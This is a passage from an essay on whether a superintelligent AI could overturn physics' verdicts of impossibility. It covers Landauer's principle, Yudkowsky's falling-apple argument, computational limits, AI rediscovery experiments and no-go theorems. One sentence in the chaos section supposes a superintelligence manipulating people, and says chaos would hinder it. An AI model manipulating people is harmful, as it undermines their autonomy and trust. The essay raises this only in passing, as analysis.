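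Szilard realised that entropy, which by the second law can never fall overall, must rise somewhere in the cycle, but he did not say where. Rolf Landauer filled this gap in 1961 by working out the minimum heat released when information is erased. A memory that holds one bit may be in either of two states. Resetting it to zero, whatever it held before, reduces the two possible states to one and lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2. The entropy of the surroundings must therefore rise by at least as much, so the memory gives off at least kT ln 2 of heat.

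In 1982 Charles Bennett applied Landauer's principle to the demon. After each cycle, the demon's memory still holds the word "left" or "right", so the engine returns to its starting point only when the demon erases that word. Erasing it dissipates at least kT ln 2 of energy, exactly the amount the engine gained. Experiments have since supported the principle, notably one that Antoine Bérut and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2012.

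A cleverer demon would do no better. *Quantum Engines and Refrigerators* (2023) explains that the work needed for erasure is proportional to the amount of information stored. A demon that ran a thousand of these engines at once would therefore gain a thousand times as much work, but would need a thousand times as much to erase its records. It could not reduce that work by compressing the records, because the random motion of molecules leaves no pattern to exploit. It could put off erasing them, but it would then be using up blank memory as fuel. Filling an empty one-terabyte drive would yield only about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ joules, enough to lift a one-milligram grain of sand by about two millimetres.

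Physicists still disagree about whether measurement or erasure prevents Maxwell's demon from violating the second law. *Quantum Thermodynamics* (2019) follows Bennett in holding that measurement can in principle be done without dissipation and that erasure preserves the law. *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) takes the opposite view. The demon fails on either account. Minagawa, Mohammady and colleagues concluded in *Universal validity of the second law of information thermodynamics* (2023) that measurement and erasure together must offset the demon's gains in every quantum procedure that is compatible overall with thermodynamics.

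Landauer's reasoning also assumes that total entropy never falls, so neither result proves the second law independently. Both show that knowledge cannot be used to get around the law as long as the knower is itself a physical system that obeys it. A computer is such a system, however well it reasons. To violate the second law, a superior reasoner would need new physics, and the evidence against such physics comes from experiments.

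### Who draws the conclusion for AI

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, holds this view while also having very high expectations of AI. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He still counts physical laws among the things that would limit it. His examples are that nothing travels faster than light, stirred pudding does not unstir, and a computer must use a minimum amount of energy for each bit it erases.

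Amodei first says that certain laws "appear to be unbreakable" and later calls physical laws "absolute". The first wording fits the evidence better. His list also includes a limit of one technology, the number of transistors that fit reliably on a square centimetre of chip, which a superior reasoner might get around with a different kind of device. He takes the laws from physics without arguing for them, so his essay adds no evidence for them, but it shows that someone can expect enormous gains from AI and still expect the laws to hold.

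The writer who would bet on AlphaZero against all the world's grandmasters thinks that a superintelligence might understand physics better than we do but very probably wouldn't overturn known laws. It would still have to get its energy from somewhere, and a heat engine taking in heat at 600 kelvin and releasing it at 300 could turn at most half of it into work, whoever designed it. Its inventions might therefore look familiar. The writer points out that AlphaZero rediscovered chess openings people have played for centuries. A commenter replied that Go, which has richer strategy, gives a different impression. That is a fair point about how surprising a superior reasoner's methods might be, but it gives no reason to think they would break physical laws.

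Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, compares the superior reasoner itself to a perpetual motion machine. In his 2025 blog post *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game*, he imagines the carmakers of 1925 investing heavily in a car that needs no fuel, and calls the promise of superintelligence "just as silly". He specifies in a footnote that he means a superintelligence "singularity", or runaway growth in machine intelligence. Lawrence hopes to find a limit on intelligence that resembles the second law, starting from Maxwell's demon. He has derived a principle equivalent to Landauer's from a mathematical model, but says the work is still a long way from its goal.

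Landauer's principle by itself is too weak a limit to rule out machines that reason better than people, because at room temperature it allows a machine to erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits a second for every watt of power. Amodei and Lawrence disagree completely about whether machines that reason better than people are coming, but both take the laws of thermodynamics as fixed.

### Where the argument runs out

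Carroll's argument covers everyday conditions, but a superior reasoner could go beyond them by designing particle accelerators or looking for something useful near a black hole. He replies that physics beyond the Core Theory is unlikely to be of practical use. By his account, the most recently discovered particle or force with a use in technology is the pion, discovered in 1947. Undiscovered particles probably either decay almost at once and take accelerators costing billions of dollars to produce, or interact too weakly for anyone to manipulate.

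This part of his case is much weaker than the rest. It depends partly on what people can imagine, and a superior reasoner might think of a use they have missed. Experimenters have begun to search beyond everyday conditions. For instance, if space had two extra dimensions, gravity would be stronger than expected at distances smaller than the size of those dimensions. Murata and colleagues calculate that collider results rule out two extra dimensions larger than about 4 micrometres, compared with a limit of 23 micrometres a decade earlier. But such searches only test possibilities somebody has thought of.

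The argument also assumes that quantum field theory describes the everyday world. The main support for this is an argument that the physicist Steven Weinberg described in *What is Quantum Field Theory, and What Did We Think It Is?*. Suppose that a theory obeys quantum mechanics and that, at low energies and large distances, it also obeys relativity and makes widely separated experiments independent of each other. Weinberg thought it "very likely" that any such theory would look like a quantum field theory at low energies, even if it was something quite different underneath, though he did not have a rigorous proof. Because relativity is one of the assumptions, Carroll's argument can't independently support the light-speed limit. The evidence for that limit has to come from experiments like those with gamma rays.

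Some philosophers of physics have doubts about the framework itself. *Spacetime emergence* (2024) points out that not all of our best physics takes the form of a quantum field theory, and that physicists often speak of a low-energy regime without the underlying theory that would justify the phrase. *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024) questions the belief that the behavior of large things always depends on the behavior of small things. That belief comes from ordinary objects, such as cloth woven from threads. It has held down to the scale of atoms, but it may not hold at the far smaller distances that quantum field theory deals with.

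Carroll himself lists several loopholes. A force might depend on how particles are arranged, so that the same electrons, protons and neutrons would produce it when arranged as a human brain but not as a cantaloupe. Quantum events that seem random might be subtly steered towards particular outcomes. Or the world might not be entirely physical. As far as he knows, nobody has carefully investigated the first possibility, though he sees little reason to.

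These objections are good reasons not to treat Carroll's conclusion as certain. They do much less to make perpetual motion plausible, because the evidence that ordinary machines conserve energy comes mostly from measuring those machines and would hold even if quantum field theory turned out to be the wrong framework. Carroll says that anyone who thinks the Core Theory fails in everyday life should specify exactly how its central equation should change. Few human sceptics could do that, but a superior reasoner might, and experimenters could then test the new equation.

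## The view that reasoning without new evidence cannot settle physics

A superior reasoner might well write down the change to the Core Theory that Carroll asks his critics for. People who hold the third view would accept it as a proposal but would not believe it until observations confirmed it.

Mathematics works differently, because a valid proof settles a question whatever the universe is like. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the prime numbers, without an experiment. In UDN's *AI Has Upended Math. Is Physics Next?*, Kenneth Chang and Katrina Miller write that theoretical physicists, by contrast, produce competing ideas that all fit the known results, and need telescopes and particle accelerators to find out which ones are wrong. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All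 Of Physics* (2026) gives quantum gravity as an example. Physicists already have several candidate theories, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, but no experiment that favours any of them. An AI might add a better candidate, but physicists would still lack an experiment that favours it.

Current models can already do much of the calculating. Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* reports that Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and a colleague collected 50 problems that physicists had solved but never published. Each would take a top physicist about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to get nearly 90 percent of them right. When the researchers asked it where it had gone wrong on the rest, it found errors in the human answers, which raised its score to 49 out of 50. All of these problems were well-defined calculations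 within existing theory, so the result doesn't count against the third view.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a much bolder claim for pure reasoning in *That Alien Message* (2008). He wrote that a superintelligence with a webcam would have invented general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". He added that the first frame might be enough if it also showed how a blade of grass bends.

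The claim is the moral of a story about an Earth where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to flicker in a code, and over a month and a half they transmit 4,194,304 bits, which form an image of objects in a universe with different physics. Another image follows every ten years, like the next frame of a film. The physicists in the story learn a great deal from each image by thinking hard. But they need the later images, because the second rules out one of their two leading theories and the third forces a major change to the other.

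The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal replied in 2023 with *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* In it, titotal argues against the claim that three frames would put Newton's law of gravity near the top of the list of hypotheses, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly likely. This is a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made. For titotal, writing down the equations doesn't count, since a monkey with a typewriter could do that.

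Under Newton's law, any two masses attract each other, yet two apples falling side by side do not visibly approach each other. If each has a mass of 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, the attraction between them is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. With nothing else acting on them, each would move only about a nanometre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder than this attraction does. An arithmetic slip makes titotal's figure for the attraction ten times smaller, but the conclusion is the same. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the eighteenth century, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

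The difference between Newton's theory and Einstein's is also far too small to see. Near the Earth's surface, relativity changes Newton's predictions by a fraction of about gR/c², where g is the acceleration of a falling object, R the radius of the Earth and c the speed of light. This comes to 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 0.7 nanometres for every metre of fall. A webcam that takes 30 frames a second records three frames in about a fifteenth of a second, during which an apple dropped from rest falls about two centimetres. The correction over that distance is about 15 trillionths of a metre, less than the width of an atom. A pixel that covers a millimetre is more than 60 million times too coarse to show it. Even a perfect camera would hardly help, because a viewer who doesn't know g in advance would count the difference as part of g.

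The three frames are therefore almost exactly as probable under Einstein's theory as under Newton's. The ratio of these two probabilities, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio, is very nearly 1, so the frames give the viewer almost no reason to change its credence in one theory relative to the other.

The frames also fit explanations that involve no attraction between masses. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything. To explain the fall by Newton's law, the viewer would have to assume an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple. Einstein's work on general relativity began with the idea that a person in a closed lift cannot tell gravity from acceleration, so the apple's motion would not rule out the spaceship.

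Defenders of the claim reply that the motion is the least informative part of the picture. Light reflects from the apple and bends in any drops of water on its skin, and the laws of light led Einstein to relativity. An apple could hardly exist without chemistry, which depends on quantum mechanics. But a webcam reduces the light to three colour values per pixel, and titotal argues that even a full spectrum would mean little to a viewer who did not know what temperature was. The pictures of an apple and a field of grass in titotal's post are also computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's, so anyone who deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world they showed.

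Yudkowsky's claim is plausible if it means only that general relativity would be among the hypotheses an AI considered. As he points out, Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein had a use for it, and a superior reasoner might try out such theories routinely. But nobody would stop calling something impossible just because one of countless possible theories allows it.

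### How much a few pictures could reveal in theory

Some people object that there must be a limit to what anyone can deduce from a small amount of data. Yudkowsky agrees, but says the limit is far higher than they imagine. He has in mind Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of learning from observations, which works as follows:

1. Treat every possible explanation as a computer program that outputs the data.
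2. Give a program that is L bits long a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so that each extra bit halves its weight.
3. Throw out every program whose output disagrees with what has been observed so far.
4. Predict the next observation from the programs that remain, in proportion to their weights.

A frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contains about 7.4 million bits before compression. Defenders of the apple claim estimate that the equations of general relativity would fit into a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits. If those equations make a program 8,000 bits longer than its rival, it starts with a weight 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ times smaller. It will still overtake the rival if the equations save more than 8,000 bits elsewhere in its description of the frames. Such a saving might seem easy because the frames contain millions of bits.

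However, the saving has to come from details that one theory explains better than the other. Yudkowsky himself says that a bit uncorrelated with a quantity carries no information about it. In titotal's comparison, a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on reveals no more than one from a Game Boy camera. Once 20 frames have shown an apple falling with constant acceleration, the next frame adds almost nothing. If the program for Newton's theory is 100 bits shorter than the program for Einstein's, and both reproduce the frames, Einstein's has about 10⁻³⁰ of the weight of Newton's, and more frames of the same kind will never change this.

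Some defenders suspect that general relativity might be as simple as Newton's theory, or simpler, to a mind that found curved geometry as natural as people find flat space. The length of a program does not depend on how long it takes to run, so the difficulty of calculating with Einstein's equations would not count against them. This might be true, but the theory's high weight would then come entirely from its simplicity and not from the apple. A rule that everything accelerates downwards at a constant rate is shorter than either theory and fits three frames just as well.

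Besides the laws, the program has to describe the camera, the apple and the planet, which may take far more bits than the laws do. An ideal reasoner might prefer more complicated laws if they made the rest of the description shorter. Many short programs with different laws would fit the same few frames, so Solomonoff induction would spread its weight over them.

No computer can carry out the full procedure. To find which programs produce the frames, it would have to know which of them ever finish running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program. An approximation could stop each program after a fixed time, but there are about 10²⁴⁰⁸ programs of 8,000 bits, far too many to try. A superior reasoner would have to take shortcuts, as Einstein did. Yudkowsky treats the method only as a theoretical limit. He would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even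 a superintelligence will never come close to using its observations efficiently.

A real AI system could read everything physicists have published, including general relativity, instead of starting with three frames. How much new physics it could derive would depend on how much existing observations can reveal.

### Chaos and the cost of calculation

A reasoner that knew all the laws of nature still could not work out many of their consequences. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and the position of every object, and could therefore calculate the whole future. AI Impacts argues that chaos makes this impossible even for a superintelligence. Better measurements help little. If an error doubles every day, each thousandfold improvement in measuring the starting conditions extends the useful forecast by only ten days.

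Averages are often predictable even when individual events are not, but in some chaotic systems the averages also change unpredictably. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, who wrote the AI Impacts article, think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people. Chaos limits forecasts of particular events without preventing anyone from learning the laws that govern them.

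Other consequences are predictable in principle but require too much computation. A semiconductor's band gap, the range of energies that its electrons cannot have, determines the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell can absorb. The gap follows from the Schrödinger equation, which physicists have known since 1926. But every electron affects every other, so an exact solution has to cover every combination of their positions. If physicists divide space into K points in each direction, they need K³ᴺ numbers to describe N electrons. A sodium atom and a chlorine atom, the ingredients of table salt, have 28 electrons in total. Even with only ten points in each direction, physicists would need 10⁸⁴ numbers to describe those electrons, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

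Physicists therefore use approximations. The local density approximation, which treats the electrons as if they formed a uniform cloud, is fast but often gives half the true band gap or less. A method called GW is more accurate but much slower. For N electrons, calculation time grows roughly as N³ with the fast method and as N⁴ with GW. If a supercomputer needs one minute for 100 electrons with the fast method and 100 minutes with GW, then 10,000 electrons will take about two years with the fast method and 19,000 years with GW. When van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev compared GW with measurements in 2006, even the full version was off by about 7 percent for calcium oxide and 11 percent for zinc oxide.

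A superhuman AI would probably find better approximations, and quantum computers may help with some of these problems. But a fast and accurate method may not exist for every material. The AI would also have to know which impurities a particular crystal contained, since they affect its band gap. A laboratory can measure the gap without solving the equation. Experiments can therefore be the only practical way to answer a question even when the known laws determine the answer.

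### "Thinkism"

In *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008), the technology writer Kevin Kelly coined that word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was responding to a scenario where a new superhuman AI within hours works out how proteins fold, then orders proteins by email and has a working nanomachine within days. Kelly thinks this confuses intelligence with work. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading all the existing papers, because the necessary data aren't in them, and experiments on living cells take months or years. He accepts that an AI would speed up science and ask questions that no human would. But he claims that even if physicists were a thousand times smarter, "without a Collider, they will know nothing new".

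That last claim is too strong. Janot and Jadach corrected the measured number of neutrino types with a better calculation, long after LEP had shut down. Without building anything, Pikovski's group overturned the argument that gravitons were undetectable. Kelly's protein-folding example is also outdated, because DeepMind's AlphaFold can now predict the shapes of most proteins. But AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, which supports his point about data.

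Some of Kelly's opponents reply that the best current laws of physics fit on a postcard. They say people needed experiments to discover those laws, but a mind that could calculate well enough would rarely need more experiments. On this view, most experiments today just save people from having to do the calculations.

Clever calculation could probably replace many experiments in engineering. But the laws of physics only describe how things change from a given starting point, so nobody could deduce from them alone what a dog is. The laws also include measured numbers, such as the mass of the electron, that no accepted theory predicts.

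The reply also gives no reason to expect that impossibility verdicts based on well-tested laws will be overturned. If the laws on the postcard are all that matter in practice, a superior reasoner has to work within them, and perpetual motion remains impossible. If something important is missing, someone has to find out what it is. Physicists have not yet reached a single answer on dark matter or quantum gravity from the existing observations. A superior reasoner might find evidence in those observations that people have overlooked, but there might not be any.

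### Rediscovering known physics

To measure how much physics a machine can discover, researchers have given it old or limited data and checked whether it reaches a known result. Such experiments are reliable only to the extent that their designers keep that result out of the data and the method.

By the early 1960s physicists had found dozens of particles with no obvious order. Murray Gell-Mann and others then noticed that many of them formed families of eight or ten, an arrangement called the Eightfold Way, which later led to the idea of quarks. Abdelhaq, Piantadosi and Quevedo looked for these families with standard statistical software in *Rediscovering the Standard Model with AI* (2025). From each particle's mass, lifetime and spin, the software placed similar particles close together on a two-dimensional map. A second program divided the map into five groups, which largely matched the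 known families. On a scale from −1 to 1, the separation between groups scored 0.6 on the map and 0.5 in the original data.

In another test the researchers gave the software only a table of which particles appear when others decay. From this it separated baryons, the class that includes protons and neutrons, from mesons. But it put the proton and neutron themselves among the mesons, because they have almost no decays to analyse.

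*NYU Abu Dhabi study shows AI can rediscover fundamental physics laws* (2026), a report by the Emirati news agency WAM, presented this as an AI independently rediscovering fundamental principles of physics. The study shows less than that. The researchers chose which three properties to use, and one of them, spin, largely separates the families by itself. To check that the software was not just sorting by spin, they added electrons and other leptons, which have the same spin as the proton, and these landed outside the families. They also set the number of groups at five, although another method that needs no preset number found similar families. As they acknowledge, the software did not identify the mathematical symmetry behind the families, discover quarks or reveal anything about how forces work.

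Hindsight is clearest in the data. The researchers used modern measurements, and their list of particles "known before 1960" includes the omega-minus. *A new game with Quark Matter Cards* (2024), which teaches the Eightfold Way through a card game, recounts that nobody had found this particle when physicists noticed the pattern in 1961. Its place at the tip of the family of ten was empty, so physicists had to trust an incomplete pattern, whereas the software received the complete set. In modern figures, the masses in the rows above the tip are about 1,232, 1,384 and 1,533 million electronvolts, so a particle at the tip should have a mass near 1,680. Experimenters found the omega-minus in 1964, with a mass of 1,672.

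*Discover the Gell-Mann-Okubo formula with machine learning* (2022) describes a search for an equation instead of a grouping. The formula relates the masses of the particles within each family. In the family of eight, the average of the nucleon and xi masses should equal three quarters of the lambda mass plus a quarter of the sigma mass. With modern values, the two sides are 1,129 and 1,135 million electronvolts. The researchers supplied masses from the two families that Gell-Mann had identified, along with search rules "inspired by physics", so people had already done much of the work.

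A machine can also learn from data without finding the law behind them. In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, the Chinese journalist 张 (2026) reports an experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues. They gave an AI model many imaginary planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits but came up with a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system.

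Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more ambitious test in New Delhi in February 2026. The test, described in El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026), is to train a model on everything people knew up to 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis predicts that an AI will pass within the next decade.

The independent researcher Michael Hla has tried something similar with a model called Machina Mirabilis. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* reports that it has 3.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Hla trained it on about 22 billion tokens, or fragments of words, from texts written before 1900. He then gave it descriptions of phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One of its outputs suggested that light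 breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the modern idea of light quanta. In most cases it failed, and 张 describes it as imitating the language of old texts without understanding how the phenomena were connected.

It failed despite a lot of help. According to Hla's notes on one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, he gave the model extra training on physics texts and then trained it to reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, including the photoelectric effect, the glow of hot objects and radioactivity. This selection was itself a hint, because physicists in 1900 knew of many puzzles but nobody could tell them which ones would require new laws. Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about the lift, and seeing why the lift mattered was a large part of the original discovery.

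Later knowledge can also leak in by accident. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained a larger model, talkie, on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930* reports that they tried to filter out later additions, such as a 1960 preface in a book from 1925. The model still picked up facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations. They also had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge its answers during part of the training. If talkie made a discovery, it would be hard to know how much of it came from the later text or from Claude's judgments.

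The failures are also hard to interpret because these models are tiny by 2026 standards. There may not be enough surviving text from before 1911 to train a large one in the usual way. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) avoids both problems by testing leading models in unfamiliar physics frameworks. A model has to infer the rules, formulate them, make predictions and review them, and it can't recall the answer from a textbook.

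In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that Einstein had too little data to find general relativity by induction, which means generalising from many examples. Einstein could not have deduced the theory's axioms either, because deduction starts from axioms. That leaves abduction, which means inventing a hypothesis that would explain the facts. Zahavy thinks language models are structurally incapable of abduction and that making them larger would not change this.

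His example supports the claim that general relativity took more than finding patterns in data, but it does not show that language models can never take such a step. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called this real conceptual progress, though he added that the AI had combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

General relativity also poses a problem for the view that reasoning counts for little without new evidence, since Einstein found the theory with very little of it. But he could draw on many earlier experiments with light, electricity and falling bodies, which gave him far more information than three frames of an apple could have. Although he calculated Mercury's 43 seconds of arc without adjusting anything to fit, Science 2.0 notes that physicists still wanted a prediction of something they did not already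 know. General relativity predicts that starlight passing close to the Sun bends by 1.75 seconds of arc, twice the Newtonian estimate. A superior reasoner might have reached this figure years before Einstein, but testing it would still have required photographing the stars around the Sun during an eclipse, as Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues did in 1919.

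## How past verdicts of impossibility have fared

Many verdicts of impossibility have turned out to be wrong, so we can use them as a rough test of the three views. In each case it matters whether someone exposed the mistake by argument or by experiment, because a superior reasoner could find a bad assumption without a laboratory but might still need one to learn a fact nobody had observed.

### What a no-go theorem leaves open

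The philosopher Radin Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, describes how such proofs work. Physicists begin with a goal, which they may hope to reach or rule out. They choose a framework, such as a particular theory or pure mathematics, make some physical assumptions, and pick a mathematical structure to represent them. They have a no-go theorem if the consequences of these choices contradict the goal, or if reaching the goal would contradict other accepted physics.

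The contradiction shows only that these elements cannot all be right. Physicists usually give up the goal, since everything else looks like established science, but they could instead drop a physical assumption, change the framework or use different mathematics. Dardashti thinks they pay too little attention to the mathematics. An experiment can show that one mathematical structure is too narrow, but it can't rule out all the more general structures that might replace it. He therefore recommends at first treating a new no-go theorem as a guide to what to try next.

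An impossibility theorem can leave much open. *Causal Trade-Offs in Superluminal Extensions of Relativity* (2026) proves that five assumptions cannot all hold in a theory that allows reference frames moving faster than light. One of the five is that experimenters can observe correlations of a kind they already see routinely, so giving it up would be absurd. The theorem does not determine which of the other four to give up.

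### Von Neumann's proof

In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that many physicists took to rule out hidden variables, which are unseen properties that would fix the apparently random results of quantum measurements. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, identify four assumptions in the proof, one of which fails. Quantum mechanics predicts that the average of the sum of two measurable quantities, R + S, equals the average of R plus the average of S, even if nobody can measure R and S together. The assumption that fails is that the same rule must hold for every group of particles with identical hidden properties.

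Electron spin shows why von Neumann's rule is too strict. In suitable units, measuring spin along either of two perpendicular directions gives +1 or −1. To measure the sum of the two, an experimenter has to use a third direction, halfway between them, and the result is +√2 or −√2. If hidden properties fixed all three results in advance, the rule would require two numbers that are each +1 or −1 to add up to √2 or −√2, which is impossible. But experiments show only that the rule holds for averages over many electrons with different hidden properties.

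The German philosopher and mathematician Grete Hermann pointed out the error in 1935. According to *Grete Hermann* (2008), physicists almost completely ignored her for nearly 30 years, until John Bell independently found the same flaw. Meanwhile, in 1952, David Bohm had published a hidden-variable theory that reproduced the predictions of quantum mechanics.

In *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, Dieks (2018) argues that Hermann and Bell misread the proof. He says von Neumann claimed only that a hidden-variable theory would need a fundamentally different structure from quantum mechanics, which Bohm's theory has. Mermin and Schack answer that von Neumann went further, writing that quantum mechanics would have to be "objectively false" for such a theory to be possible. Either way, an argument alone was enough to show that the physicists who thought von Neumann had excluded every hidden-variable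 theory were wrong.

Bell's theorem of 1964 does not rule out Bohm's theory, because Bohm's theory allows distant particles to influence each other instantly. The theorem is narrower than the flawed verdict it replaced, and it has held up.

### Supersymmetry

The Coleman–Mandula theorem of 1967 concerns two kinds of symmetry. Some symmetries involve space and time. For example, the laws of physics are the same everywhere. Others, called internal symmetries, exchange one kind of particle for another, such as a proton for a neutron. Physicists hoped to combine the two kinds, partly to explain why protons and neutrons have slightly different masses. Coleman and Mandula listed five conditions and proved that under them the two kinds must remain separate.

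Dardashti recounts that three groups nevertheless combined them between 1971 and 1974, producing what physicists now call supersymmetry. None of the groups was trying to get around the theorem, and their first papers did not mention it. Beyond the five conditions, Coleman and Mandula had taken for granted that the symmetries form a Lie algebra, in which two transformations A and B combine through the difference AB − BA. That assumption failed because the three groups used a more general structure, a graded Lie algebra, which also allows the sum AB + BA.

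Mathematicians had introduced graded Lie algebras in the mid-1950s, more than a decade before the theorem. A superior reasoner in 1967 could have found supersymmetry without any new data by examining the proof's assumptions. Reasoning alone could not have shown whether nature is supersymmetric, and experimenters have so far found none of the extra particles the theory predicts.

### Fivefold crystals

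Crystallographers had a simple proof that no crystal could have fivefold symmetry, which would make it look the same after a turn of 72 degrees. Suppose that a repeating pattern has such symmetry around many points, and that the closest two are a distance d apart. Turning each point around the other by 72 degrees, in opposite directions, gives two more points of the same kind. These are only d(1 − 2 cos 72°), or about 0.38d, apart, which contradicts d being the shortest distance.

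On 8 April 1982 Dan Shechtman examined a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese under an electron microscope and saw a pattern with tenfold symmetry. Further work traced the pattern to fivefold symmetry in the alloy. *Crystals of golden proportions* (2011), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account for the public, reports that he told himself in Hebrew, "There can be no such creature". Inside Science adds that the first journal he approached rejected his paper and that the head of his laboratory eventually asked him to leave the research group. Some colleagues suspected twinning, in which several ordinary crystals grow together and imitate a forbidden symmetry, but Shechtman knew what twinning looked like and saw that this pattern was different.

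The proof was correct, but it applies only to patterns that repeat. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains in *The Discovery of Quasicrystals* (2011), scientists had assumed since 1784 that atoms could be ordered over long distances only if their arrangement repeated. Shechtman's alloy, later called a quasicrystal, was ordered without repeating. The International Union of Crystallography responded by changing its definition of a crystal.

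An experiment exposed the mistake, though an argument could have. In 1974 Roger Penrose had published a pattern of tiles with fivefold symmetry that covers a plane in an orderly way without ever repeating. By 1982 Alan Mackay had shown that light passing through a picture of such a pattern produces sharp spots, the usual sign of a crystal. A superior reasoner might have predicted quasicrystals from this work, but predicting which alloys form them would have been much harder.

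### Abbe's limit

In 1873 Ernst Abbe worked out that a light microscope cannot separate two points closer than λ/(2n sin α), where λ is the wavelength of the light, n describes how strongly the material around the specimen bends light, and α is half the angle of the cone of light entering the lens. For visible light the limit is about 200 to 350 nanometres. A typical bacterium is about 1,000 nanometres long, so microscopes blurred most of its internal structure.

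The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Super-resolved fluorescence microscopy* (2014) describes two ways around the limit, both using molecules that glow when light hits them. In 1994 Stefan Hell and Jan Wichmann proposed using one laser to make a small spot of molecules glow, then a second, ring-shaped beam to switch off all but those at the centre. This divides Abbe's distance by √(1 + I/Iₛ), where I is the strength of the second beam and Iₛ is a threshold that depends on the dye. A beam 99 times as strong as the threshold would reduce 200 nanometres to 20. Hell's group demonstrated the method in 2000.

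The other method finds the centre of the blur made by a single molecule. With N particles of light, the error is √N times smaller than Abbe's distance, so 100 particles reduce it to a tenth of that distance. This works only if the molecules are far apart, but a detailed picture requires them to be close together. Eric Betzig solved this by locating a few at a time and combining the results.

"Abbe's diffraction limit still holds", according to Physics Today's *Chemistry Nobel honors developers of superresolution microscopy* (2014). But the assumption that neighbouring molecules have to shine at the same time was wrong. Theorists found this loophole by reasoning, and experimenters then showed that it worked.

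### Whether to trust no-go theorems

Dardashti lists other theorems that physicists have got around, including one about simulating neutrinos on a lattice and a 1980 proof that gravitons cannot be made of smaller particles. Hossenfelder says physicists have a "love-hate relationship" with no-go theorems, because the theorems save effort by ruling out options that someone might have wanted to explore.

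The philosopher Federico Laudisa is more hostile in *Against the 'No-Go' Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics* (2013). He complains that physicists have derived many negative results from assumptions that their opponents have no reason to accept. For instance, some physicists took a 2003 result by Anthony Leggett to show that quantum mechanics conflicts with realism even if distant particles can influence each other. But Leggett's version of realism requires particles to have definite properties independent of measurement. Earlier theorems had already ruled that out, and Bohm's theory doesn't need it. Laudisa would prefer physicists to state what they think exists before asking what is impossible.

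Oldofredi (2019), in *No-Go Theorems and the Foundations of Quantum Physics*, shares this worry about some theorems but defends one by Nicolas Gisin, which Laudisa had criticised. Gisin supposes that hidden variables fix the results of two distant experimenters, Alice and Bob, and reasons as follows:

1. According to relativity, some observers see Alice measure first and others see Bob measure first.
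2. If Alice measures first, her result can't depend on a setting that Bob hasn't yet chosen.
3. If all observers must agree on how her result comes about, it never depends on Bob's setting, and by the same reasoning his never depends on hers.
4. Bell's theorem shows that no theory of this kind can match quantum mechanics.

Laudisa thinks this argument is circular because it assumes that the first result has only local causes. Oldofredi replies that it would be absurd to expect Alice's result to depend on a choice nobody has made. His reply is convincing, but a supporter of Bohm can still avoid the conclusion by rejecting step 3 and supposing that one observer's order of events is the true one.

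A theorem's implications also depend on the question being asked, and it can rule out a theory of nature without ruling out a useful device. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, discusses three entangled particles whose measured correlations have no local explanation. A theorist can conclude that nature does not work locally, but an engineer can still build an ordinary machine that reproduces a standard set of these measurements, as long as one part of it sends another a single bit.

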